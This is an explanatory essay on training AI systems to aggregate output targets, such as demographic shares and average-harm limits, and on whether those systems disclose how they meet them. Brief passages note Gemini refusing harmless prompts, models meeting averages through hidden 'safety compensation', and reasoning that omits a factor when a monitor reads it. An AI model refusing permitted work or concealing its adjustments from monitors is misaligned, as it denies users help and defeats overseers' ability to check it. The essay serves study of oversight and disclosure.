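# Training AI models to quota-like output targets, and what they then disclose

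## What a quota-like target is and what counts as reporting how it was met

Image generators are AI systems that turn a written request, or prompt, into a picture. The prompt "a firefighter" doesn't specify the person's race or sex, so the system has to fill them in. A few hundred pictures are enough to show whether it draws nearly all firefighters as white men, but one picture is not. Developers who want a different mix therefore have to set a target for the whole collection, such as the share of women in it, rather than for each picture. Developers of hiring software, advertising systems and text generators sometimes set similar targets. A system can meet such a target without people outside the company knowing how, as happened with an image generator in 2022.

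### DALL·E 2 and Gemini

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a change to its image generator DALL·E 2, which it had opened to a limited group in April. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* gave the aim as pictures that "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI told users that the change applied to prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender. It also reported that, in an internal evaluation, people were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It said that it applied the technique "at the system level" but did not say what the technique was.

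A user, Andy Baio, worked it out the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how he typed that unfinished phrase as a prompt and got back people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". He concluded that OpenAI's software was adding such words to some prompts. The prompt gave no other text for the sign, so the added words appeared on it. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to the magazine that the system adds a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

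*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a layer of this type, in which the language model GPT-4 processes the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. GPT-4 checks whether the prompt asks for a person and whether it names a race or gender. If either is missing, the layer picks one at random and passes on the longer prompt. The image model is unchanged. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI's version of such a layer "did not fix the model but the user". If the layer's random draws follow world population shares, the pictures will drift toward those shares over many requests, although no rule applies to any single picture.

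OpenAI was more open about the next version in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a developer's account of a system's tests, risks and safeguards. In an early trial, the people pictured were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to rewrite users' prompts with more diverse descriptions. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change what the user meant, and that early versions sometimes put people into scenes that had none or gave human traits to things that are not human. It also conceded that the resulting mix might not match the population of any particular culture or region.

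In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after introducing it. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature so that a request for football players, for example, would produce a range of people. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and some historical pictures were inaccurate. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning consisted of further training, words added to prompts, standing instructions or something else. The statement also gave no numerical share, so Gemini is weaker evidence of a quota than DALL·E 2 with its population weights. Google began restoring pictures of people in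 August 2024, first for paying users in English. In *New in Gemini*, it credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and "clear product principles".

Other systems have the same weakness. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports tests in which researchers added diversity wording to prompts for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, then compared the people in the pictures with the true demographic record. For race, the wording raised diversity in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about a third of all cases. For gender, the loss affected about a quarter. An instruction about the general mix doesn't specify which pictures need to match a factual record.

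US federal buyers have since asked AI vendors for more disclosure. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that cites altered pictures of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, bars agencies from buying language models with deliberate ideological judgments that users cannot readily see. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), specifications or evaluations. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request at least a use policy, a summary card on the model, system or data, user guides and a feedback channel, and allows them to ask further questions about training and bias tests. A General Services Administration contract clause, effective October 19, 2026, adds a duty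 to report within seven days any material change that materially increases output bias (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### Targets, rules and the room a target leaves

A quota-like target is a training goal set on many outputs taken together: a share, a rate or an average. A per-item rule is a requirement that every single output must meet. "No nudity" is a per-item rule for an image generator, and "half of the firefighters are women" is a quota-like target. In symbols, let $g(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ has the wanted property and 0 if it does not. A rule demands $g(y_i)=1$ for every output $y_i$. A target demands only

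$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(y_i) = t,$$

where $t$ is the wanted share and $n$ the number of outputs. Anyone can check a rule one output at a time. A target needs the whole pile, which is why the testers in Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* asked DALL·E for "a successful person" 20 times and judged the set. OpenAI's population weights have the form of such a target, although it was software around DALL·E 2 that pursued them and the company described no retraining. The episode is therefore evidence about disclosure, and says little about what training does to a model.

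Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. A model scores them all and accepts everyone above a single cut-off, 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. The developer now wants demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. That target doesn't specify how to equalise the rates, and at least four methods would do it.

The model can use separate cut-offs, a stricter one for the first group and a looser one for the second, so that 30 get in from each. Ten people in the first group lose a place and ten in the second gain one. Some image classifiers trained to equal acceptance rates have learned something close to this.

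It can also cut the first group to 20 and leave the second unchanged. The rates are then equal, but twenty people are worse off and nobody is better off. This is usually called levelling down, and it has a practical counterpart in Meta's system for matching ad audiences to demographic ratios.

A less obvious method is to use a feature that correlates with group membership. Suppose 70 applicants in the second group and 10 in the first went to a certain kind of school. The model adds points for that kind of school and slightly raises the common cut-off. In the second group, acceptances might rise from 14 to 27 among those 70 and fall from 6 to 3 among the other 30. In the first group, they might rise from 4 to 5 among the 10 from that kind of school and fall from 36 to 25 among the other 90. Both groups end with 30 acceptances. The model doesn't need to use group membership to do this, but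 some members of the second group lose places in a correction meant to help their group.

Finally, the model can ignore merit and draw lots. If every applicant has a 30% chance, the expected rates are equal, though any one draw will miss by a few people.

The acceptance rates alone do not reveal which of these happened. Thirty and thirty fits separate cut-offs, the school bonus and a lottery. Twenty and twenty suggests levelling down to someone who knows the earlier figures, but a lottery with worse odds would look the same. In fact there are about $10^{51}$ ways to choose 30 people out of each hundred, and every one of them satisfies the target perfectly. An outsider who can submit test files to the model learns a good deal more:

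| Method | Swap the group label on a file | Change the school on a file | Submit the same file again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | Borderline decisions flip | No effect | Same decision |
| Levelling down | Borderline decisions flip | No effect | Same decision |
| School bonus | No effect | Borderline decisions flip | Same decision |
| Lottery | No effect beyond chance | No effect beyond chance | Decision varies |

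Separate cut-offs and levelling down give the same pattern here. To tell them apart, the tester also needs the old model's decisions, to see whether anyone gained. Real models are also messier than the table suggests. A model that never receives a group label may infer it from the rest of the file, in which case the tester will find nothing by swapping the label.

### How a target enters training

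Training changes a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour. It includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from sample answers to requests, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores it, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

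A score for one answer cannot express a share. Developers who want a share can compute it over a batch of outputs and add a regularizer, a term in the training objective that pulls outputs toward a wanted property. The quantity to minimize then looks like this:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model does its ordinary job, $R$ measures how far the batch is from the target, and the multiplier λ sets how strongly the target counts. With a small λ, the model may stop well short of the target if getting closer would make it worse at its job. This is one reason for saying "quota-like", since a legal quota is either met or not, while a regularizer allows a trade-off between the target and task performance.

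A common choice for $R$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the model's shares $P$ and the wanted shares $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

If the target is half men and half women, the divergence is about 0.19 (with natural logarithms) when 80% of the pictures show men, 0.02 at 60%, and zero at 50%. The formula uses only the shares, so a generator that reaches 50% by drawing women in every hospital and men on every building site scores the same as one that mixes them everywhere. Which of these the generator learns depends on the rest of the objective and on which change is easiest for the network to make. In a hiring model, a task term that penalizes rejecting strong applicants tends to favor separate cut-offs over a lottery, but the developer who wrote the objective may never find out which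 method the model uses.

Reinforcement learning often also uses KL divergence to keep the new model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. This favours small changes in behaviour, whether or not those changes are described anywhere people can read.

### Where a report could appear

An unreported adjustment is a change in how a model makes decisions that moves it toward its target and is not stated in its answer, its reasoning or its documentation.

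Documentation is the form of reporting that people write. It can give the target, the multiplier and, if the developer knows it, the method. OpenAI could describe the prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3 because its staff had built it. When a network learns separate cut-offs during training, nobody has designed them, so the developer has to find them before documenting them. Documentation also depends on who checks it. Hickok (2026) objected that the US guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves.

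The second place a model could report how it met the target is in its answer. For example, a hiring model could state that an applicant would have passed under the other group's cut-off. Models that return only a yes or a no cannot include this information.

Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. A monitor, meaning a person or program that checks a model's reasoning or outputs for unwanted behaviour, can search that text for signs that group membership influenced the decision. But the model generates the chain of thought, and training shapes it like any other output. It can omit a factor that influenced the decision or give a reason that didn't, so the absence of such signs may be weak evidence that group membership played no part.

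Researchers may also find an adjustment in the model's internal state, the numbers the network computes between input and output, although these numbers are not a report. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that tests what information the internal state contains. Researchers record the internal state for many applications and train the probe to predict each applicant's group from it. If the probe succeeds on new applications that omit the group label, the model has inferred something about group from the rest of the application. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers have to alter the information inside the network, or the details in the application that carry it, and see whether the decision changes.

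An adjustment is legible if someone outside the model can find and understand it from the model's words, its documentation or a test. An adjustment can therefore be legible even if nobody reports it. OpenAI did not announce the words it added to prompts in July 2022, but an ordinary user could find them by asking for a picture of a sign, because the adjustment consisted of English words that could appear on it. The same test will not reveal an adjustment that consists of slightly different weights across a whole network.

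### Omission and concealment

A missing report doesn't always mean that a developer is hiding something. Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered graphic and explicit images out of the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated fewer women than models trained on the original data, which nobody had intended. According to the DALL·E 3 card, this was likely because women were overrepresented in the sexual imagery that the filters caught. OpenAI found the shift by comparing the models, then corrected for it and reported it. Without that comparison, the shift would have gone unreported because nobody would have known about it.

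Omission means only that the adjustment is missing from the report. Concealment also requires someone who knows of the adjustment and acts to keep others from learning of it. The DALL·E 2 announcement of July 2022 falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI knew its technique and left it out, and New Scientist called the practice covert. But the company had publicly announced that a change was in place and what it was for, and it confirmed the mechanism when a journalist asked. That fits an incomplete announcement better than a plan to deceive, although the refusal of test access made it harder for outsiders to judge.

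Intentional concealment is even harder to establish in a model, because we would expect a system without any motive to be silent too. Evidence of intent would have to show that the silence depends on something, for instance that the model mentions a factor when it appears to be unobserved and omits it when a monitor is reading. The term "obfuscation" is used for reasoning text that no longer shows a behaviour that still occurs, and is deliberately neutral about intent.

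None of the usual training objectives rewards disclosure. Pretraining rewards predicting the next word correctly. Instruction tuning rewards resemblance to sample answers, which were written before the model made any adjustment and so could not describe it. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores, normally the quality of the answer. A regularizer on shares rewards only the shares, so two hiring models that use the same separate cut-offs get the same value of $R$ even if only one discloses the cut-offs in its letters. If the grader marks those letters down for being longer or more awkward, the model that discloses does worse on the task term, and training will discourage disclosure even though no one asked for that. A developer who wants the model to report how it met the target has to add a reward for reporting to the objective, and needs an independent way to check that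 the report is true.

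## A text generator trained to a set share of outputs

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman worked out how to train a language model so that a stated share of its texts has a given feature. Their main example was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, further trained on Wikipedia biographies. About 7% of the biographies it wrote were of women. They wanted to raise that share to 50% while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

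This is old work on a small model, but the target is explicit and a developer can describe the adjustment in full mathematically. It isn't evidence about what models disclose, because GPT-2 only writes the biography, with no chain of thought.

### Deriving the target

Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes text $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a biography of a woman and 0 if it isn't. Many distributions over texts have the wanted average of φ. A model that wrote one particular woman's biography half the time would qualify. Khalifa and colleagues pick the distribution $c$ that has the right share and the smallest KL divergence from the original model:

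$$\min_c \sum_x c(x)\ln\frac{c(x)}{a(x)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x c(x)\,\phi(x)=t,\quad \sum_x c(x)=1.$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each condition, λ for the share and ν for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $c(x)$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{c(x)}{a(x)} + 1 - \lambda\phi(x) - \nu = 0.$$

Solving for $c(x)$ and calling the solution $p$, we get

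$$p(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_x a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}.$$

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. The solution is unique because KL divergence is strictly convex in $c$. With several features, the exponent becomes a sum with one λ for each feature. A per-item rule is the limiting case where λ goes to infinity and the probability of texts without the feature falls to zero.

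Suppose the original share is 10% and the target is 50%. The tilt gives biographies of women a total weight of $0.1\,e^{\lambda}$ and leaves the others at 0.9. The two are equal when $e^{\lambda}=9$, so λ = ln 9, or about 2.2. $Z$ is then 1.8. Every biography of a woman becomes 9/1.8 = 5 times as likely as before, and every other biography 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is

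$$0.5\ln 5 + 0.5\ln 0.556 \approx 0.51 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

### What one number tells an outsider

For two texts in the same group, the factor $e^{\lambda\phi}/Z$ is the same and cancels:

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x')}=\frac{a(x)}{a(x')}.$$

If the original model was twice as likely to write a biography of one woman as of another, the tilted model is too. A developer who publishes λ, the original model and the test that computes φ has therefore fully described the adjustment. An outsider with access to both models' probabilities could check this description on any sample of texts, since the ratio of new to old probability should be either 5 or 0.56 for each one.

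A model could also reach 50% by making all its biographies of women about athletes, who made up a tenth of the original model's biographies of women. Its KL divergence from the original would be 0.51 + 0.5 ln 10, or about 1.66 nats. The divergence of any distribution that meets the target equals 0.51 plus its divergence from $p$. Khalifa and colleagues take this "Pythagorean identity" from information geometry. It is useful for auditing because any divergence above 0.51 nats reflects a change that the published number doesn't cover.

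The tilt has side effects. If 30% of the women in the original biographies are artists, against 10% of everyone else, artists rise from 12% of all biographies to 20%, even though the developer set no target for artists. The developer can calculate this change before training, from λ and samples of the original model. The tilt also preserves flaws in how the original model writes about a group. If the original biographies of women focus on their marriages and leave out their work, the new ones do so at the same rate, in five times as many texts.

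### Fitting a network to the target

The formula for $p$ scores finished texts, but GPT-2 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To follow $p$ exactly, it would need to weight each possible next token by the chance that the finished text will be about a woman. Khalifa and colleagues therefore split the task into two parts.

They first find λ by sampling many texts from the original model, weighting each by $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$, and adjusting λ until the weighted average of φ is near the target. They stop when the squared gap falls below 0.01. For a single share, that allows a miss of up to ten percentage points before the network is trained.

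Then they train the network, using a method called KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient. The procedure draws a text from a proposal model $q$, which at the start is the original model, and raises the network's probability of that text by a step proportional to

$$\frac{a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}}{q(x)}.$$

In the worked example, each biography of a woman initially counts nine times as much as any other biography. The trained network replaces the current proposal whenever it gets closer to $p$ than the proposal is. Texts with the rare feature then turn up more often, so they need less extra weight.

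The method moved every share in the right direction, but most of the increases fell well short:

| Training run | Feature | Share before | Share asked for | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four fields at once | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Scientists, half of them women | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
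| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

The paper's text gives 35.6% for the first run. Three more runs combined a single field with the 50% target for women, and their shares of women ended between 31.9% and 37.7%. Raising the share from a base of 7.4% to 50% needs a λ of about 2.5. The share the network reached corresponds to about 2.0, so a developer who published 2.5 would be reporting the planned value instead of the one the model reached.

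To check whether their algorithm was the problem, Khalifa and colleagues tried plain supervised training on a task that looked easier. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and trained GPT-2 to imitate most of them, holding back 500 for validation. When the model predicted the held-back texts best, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. Further training raised that share, but by then the model was memorizing its training examples. So at least part of the difficulty is getting this kind of network to satisfy a condition on whole texts while staying close to the original model.

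This weakens the one-number description, which holds for $p$, while the trained network is only close to $p$. The shortfall may be uneven. The network might write about women singers ten times as often as before and about women physicists hardly more often, and the overall share would look the same as if the increase were even. The divergence from $p$ shows that the network is off target but doesn't identify the texts responsible.

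One remedy is to correct the network's output afterwards. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) draw texts from an imperfect model and accept each with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the target $p$ relative to that model. A stricter setting brings the accepted texts closer to $p$ but discards more of the samples. They tested the method on several tasks, including generating biographies of scientists, half of them about women, and found that they could get as close to the target as they liked if they were willing to discard enough texts. People can also read the correction, because it is a written formula outside the network.

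### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Ordinary reinforcement learning also shapes the mix of outputs, but without a stated share. The usual objective is the average reward $r$ minus a penalty for leaving the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,a).$$

Its best solution is proportional to $a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, as a short proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows. If the reward is simply φ, this is the same exponential tilt with λ = 1/β. Khalifa and colleagues choose the share and solve for λ, whereas here the developer chooses β and gets whatever share results. With a base share of 10%, a β of 1 leads to 23%, a β of 0.455 to 50%, and a β of 0.1 to more than 99.9%. With a base share of 1%, a β of 0.455 leads to only 8%. Readers therefore can't predict the mix from documentation that lists only β. (If training instead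 limits average harm, the developer again states a number, and the multiplier adjusts during training to meet it.) *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) states more generally that reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly broader.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over many outputs. It is closely related to the KL penalty, because

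$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,a) = H(\pi) + \sum_x \pi(x)\ln a(x),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The KL penalty is thus an entropy bonus plus a pull toward texts that the original model found likely. Take away that pull and the best solution no longer depends on the original model at all. Four equally rewarded answers would each get 25%, which amounts to a target even if nobody thinks of it as one.

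These statements describe ideal solutions. Real networks trained to minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, as in penalized reinforcement learning, tend to miss them by ignoring part of what $p$ allows, because this objective punishes such omissions only lightly while heavily punishing texts that $p$ rules out. Khalifa and colleagues minimize the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, which punishes omissions. They trained GPT-2 to write very positive texts by several methods and drew 10,000 samples from each resulting model. The model trained with a KL-penalized reward produced one text, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", 4,418 times and another 3,560 times. All of those samples earned the full reward.

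A stronger penalty only partly fixes this, according to *ARMOR* (2026). As the penalty weight β rose, the divergence that training penalizes fell sharply, while the divergence that reflects dropped outputs fell much more slowly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling without a KL term, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. The derivation in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the penalty is weak and the network cannot represent the ideal distribution, any gain in the rate of valid answers outweighs closeness to the original model, so the search drifts toward narrow solutions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the regularized optimum gives every possible output some probability. But at a β of 0.05, a reward difference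 of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million, so an unrewarded output can keep a nonzero probability and never appear.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the fault in the reward term itself, arguing that maximizing average reward causes the collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, returned to an explicit target, one that removes wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. An adjustable setting moves training between the two directions of KL divergence. On theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, settings near the end that penalizes omitting right answers did best of all the methods they compared at finding at least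 one valid proof in 256 tries.

A developer can use a reward and a KL penalty to change the mix of a model's outputs drastically without setting a target share, and then has no target share to disclose.

### Matching stated and human distributions

Recent work asks models to match a whole distribution of outputs, not just the rate of one feature. For example, researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents want the answers to follow the distribution that real people give. Models are bad at this by default. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured the distance from the target by total variation distance,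 the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Over five such tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for plain sampling, 0.43 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.03 for description. In OLMo-2, a model family with a fully public training pipeline, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

GPT-4o described the requested distribution correctly but produced a different one, and there is no reason to think it was hiding anything. When a model is asked about its own output shares, an accurate statement of the target is therefore weak evidence of what it actually produces.

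Training narrows the gap. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Scoring the group as a whole fails here. If all 64 answers get the same score for matching the target, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing. So they score each answer $x_i$ by how rare it is among the others:

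$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right),$$

where $q$ is now the target distribution and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the fraction of the other answers that match $x_i$. If the target is 50% heads and 70% of the others came up heads, another heads scores −0.4 and a tails scores +0.4. On average, this moves the model toward the target, apart from a small bias that shrinks as the group grows.

The trained model had 1.5 billion parameters. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training cut the model's probability of heads from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times too high. In separate runs on colored balls in an urn and on people's answers to opinion questions in different countries, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance would produce. It also removed 61% to 72% of that error on a task the model had never practiced, involving the book preferences of demographic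 groups. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) reports similar transfer from supervised training on twelve models of up to 27 billion parameters, though some of them lost some arithmetic ability.

In most of these tests, the prompt contains the target, so anyone who reads the prompt knows what the model should be doing. But the biography model's 50% target exists only in the training setup and the resulting weights. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) use this kind of hidden target to try to keep a medical chatbot's outputs from revealing the makeup of the confidential records it was trained on. They trained models on patient dialogues that were 30%, 50% or 70% female, then used reinforcement learning to push each model's outputs toward 50%.

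The defense worked against simple counting. When an outsider estimated the share by tallying the sex of patients in the generated dialogues, the extra training raised the average error from 3.5 percentage points to 13.6, no better than always guessing 50%. It worked less well against an outsider who compared word frequencies with those of specially trained reference models. That error rose from 3.3 points to 8.2, still clearly better than guessing. The defense assumed that training would mostly reweight the two groups and leave the wording within each alone. To the extent that this holds, traces of the old distribution can survive in that wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to obscure demographic bias in training data. This is deliberate concealment through a quota-like target, but only the developer needs to intend it.

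### The missing test

Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no study that trains a reasoning model to an explicit share and measures whether its chain of thought or its answers mention that share. Among the nearest studies, Arabi and colleagues capped training answers at 24 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that had it, so that training would affect only the sampled number. Jang and colleagues examined step-by-step reasoning, but in a model they had not trained toward any target.

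The exponential tilt would suit such an experiment well because the researchers would know how they had adjusted the model's choices. They could train copies of one model with different values of λ, ask each copy for single biographies, and compare what it writes about its choices with the known adjustment. They would also have to decide what counts as a report. A chain of thought that reads "I'll write about a woman chemist" states the choice truthfully but omits that training made such choices five times as likely. The original model might have written the same sentence, only less often, so a monitor reading one transcript could not tell which model wrote it.

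## Language models trained to keep average harm under a limit

A quota-like target can also be an upper limit on an average. Developers want chat models to be helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, because a refusal is safe but unhelpful. One way to handle this is to train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harm score, averaged over all its answers, below a set number. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a scoring model learns to predict their choices.

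*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the three-year-old paper's objective as standard. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also starts from a limit on average harm, but it applies the trade-off while the model is writing, without changing its weights.

### How the multiplier enforces the limit

Dai and colleagues had people compare answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. The same people marked each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The team trained two scoring models on these judgments. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model gives a helpfulness score $R(x,y)$ and the cost model gives a harm score $C(x,y)$, which should be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones.

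They first wrote safety as a per-item rule, $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt and every answer. Reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee that for every answer a model might write, so they replaced the rule with an average. With $d$ as the limit, the problem becomes

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d,$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier:

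$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big)\Big].$$

If the average cost is above $d$, the last bracket is positive, and a larger λ increases the penalty for exceeding the limit. If the average cost is below $d$, the bracket is negative and the best λ is zero, which leaves only helpfulness to optimize.

In practice, training alternates small steps. The model answers a batch of prompts, the two scoring models grade the answers, and the program updates a running average of the cost. It then adjusts the multiplier by

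$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\overline{C}-d\big),$$

where $\overline{C}$ is the running average and α sets the step size. Finally, it updates the model's weights, giving helpfulness a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and harm a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

The second of the team's three training rounds started with λ = 0.5, α = 0.04 and a limit of −3. An average cost of −1 would exceed the limit by 2, so ln λ would rise by 0.04 and λ would increase to 0.52. An average cost of −5 would be 2 below the limit, and λ would fall to 0.48. Hundreds of these steps can greatly change the weight given to harm, which is one third at λ = 0.5 and two thirds at λ = 2.

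Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts, according to human labels. After three rounds of training, the last two of which used new prompts written to break the previous model, that fell to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The team also tried seven fixed weights in place of the adjustable multiplier λ. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable λ. Training with a limit on average harm can therefore leave few harmful answers, although the limit still allows them.

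### Safety compensation

Suppose a model's answers to 60% of prompts have a cost of −2 and its answers to the other 40% have a cost of +3. The average is

$$0.6\times(-2) + 0.4\times 3 = 0.$$

Average harm can meet a limit of 0 exactly, leaving the multiplier unchanged, even when 40% of the answers are harmful. A stricter limit of −3 still allows this, because the average is −3 if 60% of the answers score −7 and the harmful 40% score +3.

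The training objective also influences which prompts get harmful answers. For a given λ, training favors the answer with the highest $R-\lambda C$, if we ignore the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a refusal has C = −2 and a full answer has C = +3. At λ = 0.5, training favors the full answer if its helpfulness score is more than 2.5 points higher. The model therefore tends to give harmful answers on prompts where complying looks most helpful. Training can also offset more harmful answers by making safe answers more cautious. If the 60% of answers at −2 move to −4, the 40% at +3 can move to +6 without changing the average.

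Costs probably shouldn't offset each other like this. The cost model learns from comparisons and from safe or unsafe labels, so its score mostly reflects the estimated probability that an answer is unsafe. A cost of +3 corresponds to a 95% probability, −2 to 12%, and −10 to nearly zero. Lowering a probably safe answer's cost from −2 to −10 therefore removes little risk, but in the average it offsets an increase from −5 to +3 in another answer's cost.

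Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named this problem "safety compensation" and looked for it in training. They picked three sets of prompts, on which Alpaca-7B's average harm score began above the limit, close to it, or below it. In the set that began below the limit, nearly half the answers were unsafe. They then ran Safe RLHF, which limits the average, five times with different random seeds and counted the unsafe answers in each batch of 128. On that same set, the training brought no further improvement in safety. About a third of each batch was still unsafe at the end, compared with only a few answers under the alternative they propose.

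### Penalizing only the positive part

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, replaces each cost with its positive part, $\max(C,0)$, before averaging. The example then gives

$$0.6\times 0 + 0.4\times 3 = 1.2,$$

so a limit of 0 is broken. Making the safe answers more cautious changes nothing, because they already count as zero. The average reaches zero only when no answer has a positive cost, and the target has then become the per-item rule that Dai and colleagues began with, written as an average that reinforcement learning can handle.

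Each step adds α times this average to λ, up to a cap. In Peng and colleagues' Alpaca run, α was 0.1, λ started at 1 and the cap was 15. If the average stayed at 1.2, λ would rise by 0.12 per step and reach the cap after 117 steps. This λ never falls, so it isn't a true Lagrange multiplier. Every answer in a batch trains the model on the helpfulness reward, and unsafe answers also add the penalty.

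Peng and colleagues compared the methods on a test set of prompts, scoring the answers with the cost and reward models that Dai's team had released:

| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe answers (cost ≤ 0) | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |
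| Llama 3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest case of compensation. Its average was almost seven points below the limit of 0, and 23% of its answers were still unsafe. (The average could sink that far because the researchers didn't let λ fall below 1.)

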